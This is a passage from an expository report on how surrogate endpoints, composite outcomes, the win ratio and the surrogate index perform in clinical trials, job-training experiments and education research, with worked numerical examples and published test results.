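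The criterion is difficult to apply. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since the surrogate has to account for the treatment's entire effect. A small trial can also appear to meet the criterion because it has too few patients to detect the part of the effect that bypasses the surrogate.

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains a subtler problem, which arises when something else affects both the surrogate and the final outcome. Suppose tumours shrink more readily in fit patients. An untreated patient whose tumour shrinks is then probably very fit, while a treated patient with the same result may be only averagely fit, because the drug helped shrink the tumour. Comparing their final outcomes makes the drug look worse than it is, even in a randomised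 trial.

### The surrogate paradox

The toxic drug in the example illustrates what statisticians call the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better final outcome, yet the treatment makes the final outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013) describes three possible causes of the paradox in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*.

A treatment can improve a surrogate but also have a direct effect, such as toxicity, that harms patients through a route that bypasses the surrogate. A surrogate can also mislead because of confounding. Irregular heartbeats may partly be a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. This could partly explain the CAST results, though the investigators reported that the mechanism behind the deaths was unknown.

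The remaining cause is that the treatment may improve the surrogate in one set of patients while the surrogate matters for another set. For example, a drug might be given to 100 patients whose blood test is either normal or abnormal. In 50 of them, the drug turns an abnormal result normal, but the result doesn't affect their survival. In another 20, it turns a normal result abnormal, and these patients survive only if the result is normal. The drug has no effect on the other 30. On balance, 30 more patients have a normal result, and a normal result never hurts anyone and saves some. But the drug kills 20 patients, with no toxicity or confounding. Average effects can't reveal this, because they don't show whether the patients whose surrogate improved are the ones whose survival depends on it.

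Statisticians have looked for conditions that rule the paradox out. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that, unlike earlier ones, can be tested, because they involve only observed data. For most surrogates, however, researchers have turned to more direct evidence, namely how well the surrogate performed in earlier trials.

### Association across patients and across trials

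This approach, which grew out of *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998), separates two associations. *Individual-level* association is whether patients with a better surrogate result also have a better final outcome. Researchers can measure this in any group of patients. *Trial-level* association is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more. Measuring this requires a collection of trials, because each trial supplies only one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the final outcome.

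The analyst plots each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the final outcome on the other, and fits a line. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in final effects that the line explains. Both R² and the correlation can make a surrogate look more predictive than it is. If R² is 0.5, the typical error in predicting a new trial's final effect is still √(1 − 0.5), or 71%, of what it would be if the analyst ignored the surrogate and always guessed the average effect. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival*, a 2026 analysis of breast cancer trials, reports a "strong" correlation of 0.71, which is an R² of 0.51.

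The table shows four results collected by Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. Complete response (short for pathological complete response) means that a pathologist finds no remaining cancer in the tissue removed in surgery after drug treatment. Disease-free and progression-free survival measure the time until the cancer returns or grows, respectively, or the patient dies. The last column applies the cut-offs of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, as given in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. The institute considers a surrogate highly reliable if the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is entirely at or above 0.85, and invalid if it is entirely at or below 0.70.

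| Surrogate and final outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Prediction error remaining | By the German cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response, for event-free survival in breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | 98% | Invalid |
| Disease-free survival, for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | 39% | Uncertain |
| Progression-free survival, for overall survival in colorectal cancer (earlier trials) | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) | 14% | Highly reliable |
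| The same (later analysis) | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) | 73% | Uncertain |

Complete response strongly predicts how individual patients will do. Those who achieved it had less than half the rate of relapse or death of those who did not (hazard ratio 0.44). But how much a treatment raised the rate of complete response barely predicted how much it would delay relapse. Some researchers attributed this to the small number of trials and the variety of treatments in them, and argued for accepting the surrogate based on the association in individual patients alone. Buyse and colleagues reply that this association is not enough, even if the analysis was flawed, because factors that improve a patient's prognosis can improve both outcomes without either affecting the other.

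They also describe a non-biological cause. Doctors may give more aggressive treatment after surgery to patients who did not have a complete response. If that treatment works, a drug with a low response rate can have the same survival as one with a higher response rate. The surrogate then loses its trial-level association with survival because doctors act on it, even if it lies on the causal path.

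Disease-free survival did much better, and it saves a lot of time. In the HER2-positive trials, a fifth of the patients had relapsed or died after about 6 years, while it took about 13 years for a fifth to die. However, Buyse and colleagues' figure of 0.85 excludes one outlying trial. Disease-free survival also counts deaths, so some of its agreement with overall survival is automatic, much as the index of health and cost in Obermeyer and colleagues' study agreed with a test close to one of its own components.

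The colorectal result shows that a surrogate can become less predictive over time. Progression-free survival predicted overall survival almost perfectly when doctors had few treatments to offer once the cancer had grown. The association weakened as more treatments became available, because what happened after progression then had a larger effect on how long patients lived. A surrogate that worked for older drugs may also predict poorly for a drug that works in a new way. Technology companies face both risks when they apply trial-level methods to past experiments.

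### How many surrogates pass

Surrogate endpoints in cancer trials have mostly been poor predictors of survival. In 2015, Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed the published trial-level tests and found that a majority showed little correlation with survival, according to Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015). Targeted Oncology reports that a 2025 meta-analysis concluded that complete response is not a surrogate for survival in rectal cancer. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* cites a review of cancer drugs approved on surrogates, in which only 14% later showed a gain in survival. That figure may understate the benefit, because patients in the control group often receive the new drug once their cancer progresses, but the gap between improving a surrogate and demonstrably prolonging life is still large.

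Regulators accept many surrogates that nobody has tested in this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a table of surrogates that companies may use in trials that support approval. Joshua Wallach and colleagues, in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), searched for meta-analyses of trials behind the surrogates listed for chronic diseases other than cancer. There were 37 such surrogates, and 22 of them had no meta-analysis, according to FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says*. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that few of the others had strong evidence of an association with clinical outcomes. Nobody knows whether the surrogates without a meta-analysis would pass such a test.

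The findings are similar in England, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service should pay for. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 of NICE's cancer appraisals, which involved 37 surrogates. Evidence from randomised trials supported 11 of the surrogates, and observational studies supported 7. Another 12 were based on clinical opinion, and the remaining 7 had no supporting evidence.

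The standard of evidence for surrogate endpoints may be falling. FDA officials used to say that a surrogate for traditional approval usually needed at least a meta-analysis of trials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that they now say they consider a range of sources, including evidence about biological mechanisms. CAST shows the risk of relying on mechanisms, since the case for suppressing irregular heartbeats seemed sound. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the share of cancer drugs approved on response rate, a measure of tumour shrinkage, rose from 10% in 2006–2010 to 42.6% in 2021–2025. According to the same research, response rate correlates with survival more weakly than progression-free survival does.

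A weak surrogate may be acceptable when patients have few other options and cannot wait. The FDA's accelerated approval pathway allows surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. When the surrogate is complete response in breast cancer, the agency still requires evidence on long-term outcomes before it grants full approval. This arrangement is sensible if the later trials take place and the agency acts on their results.

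### A composite that falls while deaths do not

Deaths and other serious events may be too rare to show a difference between treatments in a trial of affordable size. Researchers therefore often use a composite endpoint, which counts the patients who have *any* of several events, such as death or admission to hospital. Including death also keeps researchers from mistaking a lethal drug for one that prevents admissions, since patients who have died cannot be admitted.

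Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group. In the control group, 50 die and 150 others are admitted to hospital. In the treatment group, 50 die and 100 others are admitted. The number of patients who meet the composite endpoint is 200 in the control group and 150 in the treatment group, a reduction of 25%. If the treatment had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. A report could truthfully state that the treatment reduced "death or hospital admission" by a quarter, even though the same number of patients died in both groups. The trial also provides little evidence about the treatment's effect on deaths, because the results are compatible with anything from a 32% fall to a 47% rise.

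When no patient has both events, the composite's reduction is an average of the reductions in its components, each weighted by its share of the events in the control group:

(50/200) × 0% + (150/200) × 33.3% = 25%

The formula gives a death and an admission the same nominal weight, but admissions have three times the influence on the percentage because they are more common. The composite also treats the two as interchangeable, so it would still have fallen by 25% if 60 treated patients had died and 90 had been admitted.

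Most trials count only each patient's first event, so their main analysis leaves out later events, including deaths. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, give the example of EMPEROR-Preserved, a heart failure trial whose main analysis ignored 148 cardiovascular deaths, nearly a third of the total, because those patients had already been counted for a heart failure hospitalization.

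### How often lesser components drive the result

*Validity of composite end points in clinical trials* (Montori, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues, 2005) sets out the standard test for interpreting a composite endpoint. Its components should matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often, and respond about equally to the treatment.

Cardiovascular trials often meet none of these criteria. In *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues reviewed 114 trials published in six leading journals in 2002 and 2003. Eleven doctors sorted the components into five levels of importance to patients.

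| Importance | Typical component | Median rate in control group | Reduction in risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Death | 3.3% | 8% (4 to 13) |
| Critical | Large heart attack | 3.3% | 7% (−38 to 38) |
| Major | Non-fatal heart attack | 3.7% | 15% (6 to 23) |
| Moderate | Procedure to reopen an artery | 12.3% | 25% (16 to 33) |
| Minor | Angina | 8.0% | 33% (7 to 51) |

The events that mattered less to patients were more common and responded more to treatment, so they dominated the composites. The figure for minor events comes from only nine trials, but the contrast between deaths and moderate events is well supported.

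Of the 46 composites with unequal components and enough data to separate them, 27 showed a statistically significant benefit. When Ferreira-González and colleagues removed the moderate and minor components, only seven still did. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because removing components leaves fewer events and makes any effect harder to detect. The other 20 treatments may still have prevented serious events, but those trials could not establish that they did.

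One example is a trial of irbesartan in 1,715 people with diabetes and kidney disease. Irbesartan reduced the composite outcome by 24% compared with another drug. Most of this reduction came from a surrogate within the composite, a doubling of creatinine, which is a blood marker of kidney function. Doublings made up most of the events and were 39% less frequent with irbesartan. Deaths were 5% higher, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

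Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* looked at 40 trials published in 2008 and judged the components unequal in importance in 28 of them, 20 of which combined death with hospital admission. Only one trial gave a good reason for its choice of components. Sixteen trials found a statistically significant effect on the composite, and the abstracts of 11 of these wrongly implied that the effect applied to the most important component. *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint* reviewed 63 cardiovascular trials and found that procedures to reopen arteries were again the least important component but the most frequent and the most responsive to treatment. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (2026) found that the frequency of the reference outcome and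 the size of the composite effect explained how much bias a composite introduced, while the number and type of components did not.

### The win ratio

To calculate the win ratio, which Pocock and others introduced in 2012, the analyst ranks the components by importance and compares every treated patient with every control patient. If one of the two died first while both were under observation, the other wins. If neither died in that time, the analyst compares them on the next outcome, such as who went to hospital first. Pairs still undecided after the last outcome are ties. The win ratio is the number of pairs the treated patient won divided by the number they lost.

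The invented trial has a million pairs. This calculation ignores the timing of events to keep the arithmetic simple. The treated patient is alive and the control patient dead in 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs, and the reverse is true in another 47,500. Among the pairs where both are alive, the treated patient avoids hospital and the control patient doesn't in 850 × 150 = 127,500, and the reverse is true in 100 × 800 = 80,000. That makes 175,000 wins and 127,500 losses, for a win ratio of 1.37. The table compares this with the version of the trial in which ten more treated patients die.

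| | Deaths unchanged | Ten more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, control and treatment | 50 and 50 | 50 and 60 |
| Admissions, control and treatment | 150 and 100 | 150 and 90 |
| Fall in the conventional composite | 25% | 25% |
| Win ratio | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| Wins minus losses, as a share of all pairs | 4.75% | 4.55% |

The extra deaths barely change the result. The win ratio compares patients on death first, but a pair settled by a hospital admission counts as much as one settled by a death. Each outcome's weight therefore depends on how often it settles a pair, even though nobody chooses the weights explicitly.

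The win ratio corrects faults in the conventional composite. In PARTNER, a trial of a new way to replace heart valves, 61 patients died after going back to hospital. The win ratio counted all of these deaths, while a first-event analysis missed them. Most of the treatment's advantage came from survival. The win ratio can also use repeat admissions, walking tests and symptom questionnaires, which a count of events can't easily include.

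However, any outcome added to the hierarchy can become the main source of the result. TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device for a leaking heart valve, reported a win ratio of 1.48. Almost all of the advantage came from the last outcome in the hierarchy, a questionnaire about patients' health, and the patients knew whether they had received the device. In DAPA-MI, a trial of the drug dapagliflozin after heart attacks, serious events were rare, so the investigators replaced their original composite with a hierarchy of seven outcomes. The win ratio was 1.34 and highly significant, but the largest contribution came from weight loss, the last outcome on the list. The original composite of cardiovascular death and admission for heart failure showed no effect. Pocock and colleagues doubt that the analysis captured a meaningful benefit.

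Ties make the win ratio harder to interpret. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* (2026) re-analysed five trials, including IAMI, which tested flu vaccination after a heart attack. In IAMI, 88% of the pairs were tied and the win ratio was 1.40, so the vaccinated patient won about 7% of all pairs and lost about 5%. The win odds, which count each tie as half a win and half a loss, were 1.04. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could get a very different impression of the trial. Pocock and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between wins and losses beside the ratio, separately for each outcome, which would have made the problems in TRILUMINATE and DAPA-MI easy to see.

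### Ranking whole patients

Desirability of outcome ranking compares treatments by patients' overall condition. Clinicians agree on a short list of states from best to worst, for example cured without side effects, cured with side effects, not cured, and dead, and place each patient in one of them. The analyst then calculates the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient ends up in a better state than a randomly chosen control patient, counting a tie as half. If the treatments do not differ, this probability is 50%.

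This brings benefits and harms to the same patient into one judgment, whereas a conventional trial may report cures in one table and side effects in another. The SOS-AMI trial, which Pocock and colleagues describe, uses a similar six-step scale, from death within seven days to no event, and will be analysed with the win ratio. But the ranking records only which state is better, not by how much. For the invented trial, with the states event-free, admitted and dead, the chance of a better outcome is 52.4%, and with ten more deaths it is still 52.3%. A patient can't learn from either figure what the treatment is likely to do, and splitting one state into two can change the figure.

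Explicit weights would distinguish the two versions of the trial. In the second, the treatment causes 10 more deaths and prevents 60 admissions, so it is better overall only if a death counts for less than six admissions. Pocock and colleagues say that weighted composites are not more widely used because weights are hard to agree on and the resulting analysis is complicated. But rejecting this treatment does not require an exact weight, since almost everyone would consider a death worse than six admissions.

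## Long-run randomised studies: predicting late effects from early outcomes

Economists who study schooling and job training also have to weigh several early outcomes, and they often wait longer for final results, since a programme for children may take twenty years to show its effect on earnings. They have developed a composite that uses data to weight each early outcome by how well it helps to predict the long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues set out this method in *The Surrogate Index* (2025), first circulated as a working paper in 2019. Researchers can test it on long-running experiments by hiding the late results, predicting them from the early ones and comparing the predictions with the actual results.

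### How the surrogate index works

Suppose a government randomly assigns unemployed people to job training or to a control group, and measures their earnings and employment after one year. It wants to know how the training will affect earnings nine years later. It also has older records on other people, which show both their early outcomes and their earnings nine years on, but not who received training. The analyst takes three steps:

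1. Use the older records to fit a model that predicts late earnings from the early outcomes and from background facts such as age. The model's prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment, in both groups.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

In symbols, let Y be the long-term outcome, S the early outcomes and X the background facts. The index is the average of Y in the older records among people with the same S and X:

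h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

estimated effect = average of h in the treatment group − average of h in the control group

If the model is linear, the predicted late effect is the sum of the treatment's effects on the early outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's weight. Suppose the index estimated from the records is 0.8 × earnings + 3,000 × employment, where earnings are in dollars a year and employment is 1 for people with a job and 0 for everyone else. If training raises early earnings by $500 a year and the employment rate by 0.1, the predicted effect on late earnings is 0.8 × 500 + 3,000 × 0.1 = $700 a year.

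Now suppose the training also draws people away from a trade they would otherwise have learned, which lowers their later earnings by $200 a year but doesn't show in their earnings or employment at the one-year mark. The true effect is then $500, but the index still gives $700. If the hidden loss were $900, the training would lower late earnings by $200 while the index still predicted a gain of $700, an example of what clinical trial researchers call the surrogate paradox.

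The weights in this index reflect how well each early outcome predicts the long-term one, so nobody has to decide how much a job is worth compared with a dollar of early income. Choosing the long-term outcome is still a value judgment. A government that also cares about people's health in nine years needs a second index and a way to weigh the two.

### The assumptions

Athey and colleagues show that the effect on the index equals the effect on the long-term outcome under three assumptions. One is *unconfounded treatment*, which means that the people who received the treatment do not differ systematically from those who did not, after adjusting for background facts. Randomisation ensures this.

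*Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of early outcomes. Among people with the same early outcomes and background, the long-term outcome must be statistically independent of the treatment. The hidden cost in the training example violates this condition.

*Comparability* means that the relationship between early and late outcomes is the same in the older records as in the experiment. Earlier work on surrogates relied on this assumption without stating it. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie gives the example of an analyst who studies a training experiment in Guatemala and uses Mexican social security data to learn how early jobs relate to later ones.

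Researchers cannot test these assumptions with the data the method uses, because the experiment has no data on the long-term outcome and the records have none on the treatment.

Surrogacy can fail even if the treatment has no hidden effect of its own. McKenzie illustrates this with wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 100 women, 50 always work, 20 work only while an employer receives a subsidy for them, and 30 never work. In records from before the subsidy, every woman with a job at 23 still has one at 30, so early employment predicts later employment perfectly. The subsidy raises employment at 23 from 50 women to 70, so the index predicts 20 extra jobs at 30. But those 20 women stop working when the subsidy ends, so the subsidy has no effect on employment at 30. Another measurement at 24 would not help if the subsidy were still running.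 McKenzie has more confidence in an index that includes some measurements taken when nobody is receiving the treatment.

Suppose surrogacy fails, but the treatment changes the long-term outcome by at most c among people with the same early outcomes. If the samples are comparable, the index is wrong by at most c, and by less if the early outcomes differ sharply between treated and untreated people. The analyst has to supply c from outside the data. Athey and colleagues prove that without such a limit, and with an outcome that can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

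### Why several surrogates help

A school programme may raise later wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills. An index that measures all three can capture the whole effect, but one with only a mathematics score misses any wage gains that come through language and social skills.

Using several surrogates also helps when each is a noisy measure of the same thing. Athey and colleagues give the example of a written and an oral exam that both measure skill. Suppose skill has a variance of 1, and each exam adds an independent error, also with a variance of 1. Half the variation in scores on one exam is then error, so a regression of wages on those scores estimates only half of skill's true effect. A programme that raises skill by one point still raises the average score by one point. An index based on one exam therefore predicts half the programme's effect on wages. With two exams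 it predicts two-thirds, and with four it predicts four-fifths.

Shared error limits this gain, as it did for composites that rank patients. If the exams also share an error with a variance of 0.5, perhaps because some pupils speak the exam language poorly, the index predicts 40% of the effect with one exam, 50% with two and 57% with four. Adding more exams can never raise this share above two-thirds.

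In these cases the index underestimates the effect. It overestimates the effect when a treatment raises the surrogate without raising the outcome it stands for. Athey and colleagues describe a company that has run informative advertisements and found that people who click on them often buy the product. If the company then tests a clickbait advertisement, clicks rise but purchases do not. Adding time spent on the website to the index will probably reduce the error, because clickbait does less to hold people's interest. But an advertiser who knows the index can also look for ways to keep people on the page.

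### Nine years of job training from eighteen months of data

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned people in several counties to the programme or to a control group, and later studies covered their outcomes over nine years (36 quarters). Riverside, where staff urged people to take any job they could find, had 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Over the nine years, the programme raised average employment there by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and average quarterly earnings by $249 (standard error $84).

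For the test, Athey and colleagues pretended not to know Riverside's long-term results. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the programme there. These sites emphasised training more than Riverside did, and their participants differed substantially from Riverside's in ethnicity and previous employment. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the early quarters. The table compares the index with a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

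| Early quarters used | Employment: effect so far (points) | Employment: index (points) | Earnings: effect so far | Earnings: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | $122 | $42 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | $261 | $155 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | $327 | $239 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | $354 | $249 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | $322 | $241 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 | $249 | $211 |

With six quarters of data, the index comes close to the nine-year result for both outcomes. Five quarters were enough to bring it within two standard errors, while the simpler method needed more than 25 because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index allowed for the fading because not everyone in the other counties who had a job early on kept it. Athey and colleagues say the index with all 36 quarters should match the experiment exactly, but the table shows 5.8 points against 6.4, so a gap of half a point between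 any two of these figures means little.

The test is easier to pass because the nine-year average includes the six early quarters used to predict it, and those quarters supply about 30% of the total effect on employment. If they are excluded, the published figures imply that the index predicted an effect of 5.0 points over the remaining seven and a half years, which is still close to the actual effect of 5.3.

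The prediction from early outcomes was also more precise than the experiment's own long-term result. Athey and colleagues report a standard error 35% smaller, though their rounded figures of 0.6 and 1.2 points suggest an even larger reduction. The prediction is more precise because it leaves out much of the variation in late employment caused by things unrelated to the programme, such as illness or a factory closing. It also leaves out any late effect of the programme that the early outcomes don't reflect, so the gain in precision depends on surrogacy.

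Athey and colleagues credit Kevin Chen and David Ritzwoller with finding a mistake in an earlier version. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) explains that the mistake affected the formula for the best precision any estimator can achieve. Correcting it did not change the main result, that the effect on the index equals the long-term effect under the three assumptions.

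### Checking the assumptions in Riverside

Because Riverside's long-term results exist, Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions directly. For surrogacy, they checked whether the programme still predicted long-term employment among people with the same early outcomes. With one quarter of data it did, with a difference in employment of 5.2 points. With six quarters the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

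The comparability assumption fit the data less well. Given the same six quarters of early outcomes, long-term employment was 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than in the other counties, a statistically significant gap. Given twelve quarters of outcomes, the gap was 1.5 points.

This failure may not have biased the estimate. According to Athey and colleagues' formula for the bias, a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the analyst subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. Only a gap that varies with the early outcomes distorts the estimate. For example, if early jobs lasted longer in Riverside than elsewhere, the index would undervalue the extra early jobs that the programme created. The comparability test measures only the average gap, so it can flag a gap that causes no bias and miss one that does.

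The bounds show that the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, and using only the fact that employment must lie between 0% and 100%, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 percentage points. Without comparability, it could be anywhere from −7.6 to 19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so dropping either assumption leaves it unclear whether the programme helped.

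An analyst who does not yet have the long-term outcome can check the index against outcomes that arrive in the meantime. McKenzie reports that in the earlier version of the study, an index based on six quarters closely tracked the experimental results after two, three and four years. This check is useful for any composite, but it would miss an effect that reversed in the eighth year.

Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies of the same kind of programme. This is sensible, because no single study can verify the assumptions behind an index, and it resembles the trial-level tests of surrogates in medicine. The job-training result is only one entry, from one state and one period, and it concerns predicting later employment from early employment. Companies that run many experiments can collect such evidence faster, and Netflix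 has tested surrogate indices on its own experiments.

### Nine trials in poorer countries

An independent test gave less encouraging results. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied the method to nine randomised trials in development economics. The programmes included cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan and an empowerment programme in Bangladesh. The trials followed people for 5 to 20 years.

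For each trial, they first estimated the true long-term effect from the late results. They then hid those results, built an index from earlier survey rounds and compared its estimate with the true one. They fitted the index on the trial's own control group, so comparability was about as easy to satisfy as it can be. An analyst using records from another population would probably do worse.

The table shows results for five ways of building the index. Lasso is a form of regression that drops weak predictors. M-lasso, which Bernard and colleagues devised, also keeps early outcomes that differ between the treatment and control groups. XGBoost combines many decision trees. The figures are in standard deviations of the long-term outcome. The typical error combines the average bias with how much the bias varies from case to case.

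| Method | Average bias | Typical error | Average bias with background variables | Typical error with background variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best surrogate | −0.059 | 0.110 | −0.069 | 0.134 |
| Regression on all surrogates | −0.049 | 0.105 | −0.064 | 0.131 |
| Lasso | −0.051 | 0.104 | −0.054 | 0.101 |
| M-lasso | −0.050 | 0.102 | −0.064 | 0.127 |
| XGBoost | −0.057 | 0.115 | −0.060 | 0.113 |

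The average true effect was 0.105, so the index captured only about half of it, and the typical error was as large as the effect. Combining many surrogates was barely better than using the single best one. The surveys may have left the same routes from treatment to outcome unmeasured in every round, in which case combining their answers could not make up for the missing information.

Bernard and colleagues suggest two causes of the underestimate. The more convincing one is that the missing routes usually work in the same direction as the measured ones. For example, deworming may raise income through social skills as well as education, so an index that contains only education would count only part of the benefit. The other is that the model's predictions for individuals cluster too closely around the average. But predictions from imperfect information should cluster this way, and under surrogacy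 and comparability the clustering doesn't change the difference between the groups. It does cause bias if the surrogates are noisy measures, like the exams in the earlier example.

For most methods, adding background variables such as household wealth made the bias worse, even though it should bring the index closer to satisfying surrogacy. Richer children are more likely both to attend high school and to go on to university, so a model that ignores wealth overestimates how much high school increases university attendance. In these trials, this overestimate seems to have offset some of the underestimate. Bernard and colleagues rightly advise against relying on two errors to cancel.

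They expected the index to predict less accurately over longer periods. Each extra year between the last surrogate and the outcome increased the size of the error by 0.006 to 0.009 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Over ten years, though, this would add 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, about as much as the average error itself, so the result is inconclusive. Researchers also tend to follow people for many years when early effects look likely to last, and these may be the easiest cases to predict.

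Indices that predicted people's long-term outcomes more accurately were not clearly better at estimating the treatment's effect. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, but this variation made no detectable difference to the bias in the estimated effects. As with complete response in the cancer trials, a composite's success at predicting how individuals will do is therefore weak evidence that it can be used to choose between programmes.

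### What the bias means for a decision

In the nine trials, the index's standard errors were on average 52% of those from the actual long-term results. Bernard and colleagues conclude that some researchers might prefer the index even after the long-term data arrive, but their figures suggest that this would rarely be wise. If a new study resembles the nine, the typical error of 0.102 outweighs the gain in precision unless the long-term estimate has a standard error above about 0.12. A trial that randomises individuals into two equal groups reaches that standard error with about 280 people. For a larger trial, the index is useful mainly because it is available years earlier.

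They also suggest treating the index's estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. The estimate was too low on average, but the bias varied widely. If the bias is normally distributed, the estimate would be too high in more than a quarter of cases.

An index can also overestimate long-term effects if it is fitted to records in which early success attracted further investment, a problem addressed in *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021). For example, a company might offer more support to customers whose spending has begun to rise. The support then increases their later spending, so an index fitted to these records overstates how much the early rise contributed. When the company tests something new, the index predicts too large an effect. The paper proposes estimating the effect of the later investments and removing it from the historical data before fitting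 the index.

### Methods that relax surrogacy

If the older records show who received the treatment, the analyst doesn't need to assume surrogacy. Chen and Ritzwoller describe a model, proposed by Athey and two co-authors in 2020, in which the treatment can affect the long-term outcome other than through the early outcomes. Free university tuition, for instance, may help students finish their degrees as well as enrol. In place of surrogacy, the model assumes that any hidden differences between treated and untreated people in the records affect the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes. It can't be used for a treatment that nobody in the records has received.

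Other methods keep the original data and weaken the assumption. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) lets the analyst specify how treatment and long-term outcome remain related among people with the same early outcomes and background. The method recovers the long-term effect if that relation is known and the samples are comparable. If the relation is unknown, it gives the range of effects consistent with the data. This is more informative than a single estimate that assumes no such relation, but readers still have to judge which relations are plausible.

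Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, deal with hidden factors, such as motivation, that distort the link between early and late outcomes. Their method uses other variables as proxies for the hidden factor, so an analyst needs reasons to believe that these variables reflect it. They apply the method to Job Corps, an American training programme for young people.

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) addresses how to estimate the effects of long-running treatments, such as a permanent change to an app, from experiments that last only a few weeks. It uses surrogates to link each period to the next. In simulations with four surrogates, estimates were better when the model included more of them. The published version reports that the method outperformed existing ones in two experiments on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, each with more than a million users.

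### What teachers change besides test scores

A composite can also predict late effects without taking its weights from the late outcome. American school districts often judge teachers by value added, which is how much more their pupils' test scores improve than the pupils' earlier records would suggest. Jackson (*What Do Test Scores Miss?*, 2018) asked whether a composite of pupils' behaviour would reveal effects of teachers that test scores miss. The figures in this section are from his 2016 working paper, which covers 573,963 ninth-grade pupils in North Carolina, most of them aged 14 or 15.

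Jackson's behaviour index is

0.38 × grade average + 0.31 × moved up to tenth grade on time − 0.15 × suspended − 0.21 × log(1 + days absent)

The weights come from a statistical method that estimates what the four measures have in common. The method uses no later outcomes, so high-school graduation is a held-out outcome. The study was not randomised. Jackson compared pupils in the same school who took the same courses at the same level, and estimated each teacher's effect from years other than the one he was predicting.

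Teachers who raised test scores often did not improve behaviour, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.22. A teacher one standard deviation better than average at raising test scores increased pupils' chance of graduating by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 1.46 points for a teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour. But the behaviour index did not improve predictions of pupils' scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, so which measure of teaching is better depends on the long-term outcome.

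Using both measures roughly quadrupled the variation in teachers' effects on graduation that Jackson could predict. If both effects were equally easy to measure, the difference between 1.46 and 0.12 would imply a nearly hundredfold increase, so a single teacher's effect on behaviour is probably very hard to estimate. The index is therefore more convincing as evidence that teachers matter in ways that tests miss than as a way to rank individual teachers.

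Some of the agreement between the index and graduation could come from lenient grading, since a lenient teacher can give higher grades and pupils must pass English and mathematics to graduate. Jackson therefore repeated the analysis using pupils' grades in the following year, when they had other teachers. The estimated effect on graduation was again 1.46 points, but it was less precise.

There is also disagreement about what the index measures. A critic writing for the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ) objects that grades reflect academic ability as well as behaviour, and says that the index no longer predicted the later outcomes once Jackson removed grades from it. Jackson agrees that grades reflect both, but reports in his working paper that the results hold without them. If the critic is right, most of the index's predictive value comes from grades, and the name "behaviour index"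 is misleading.

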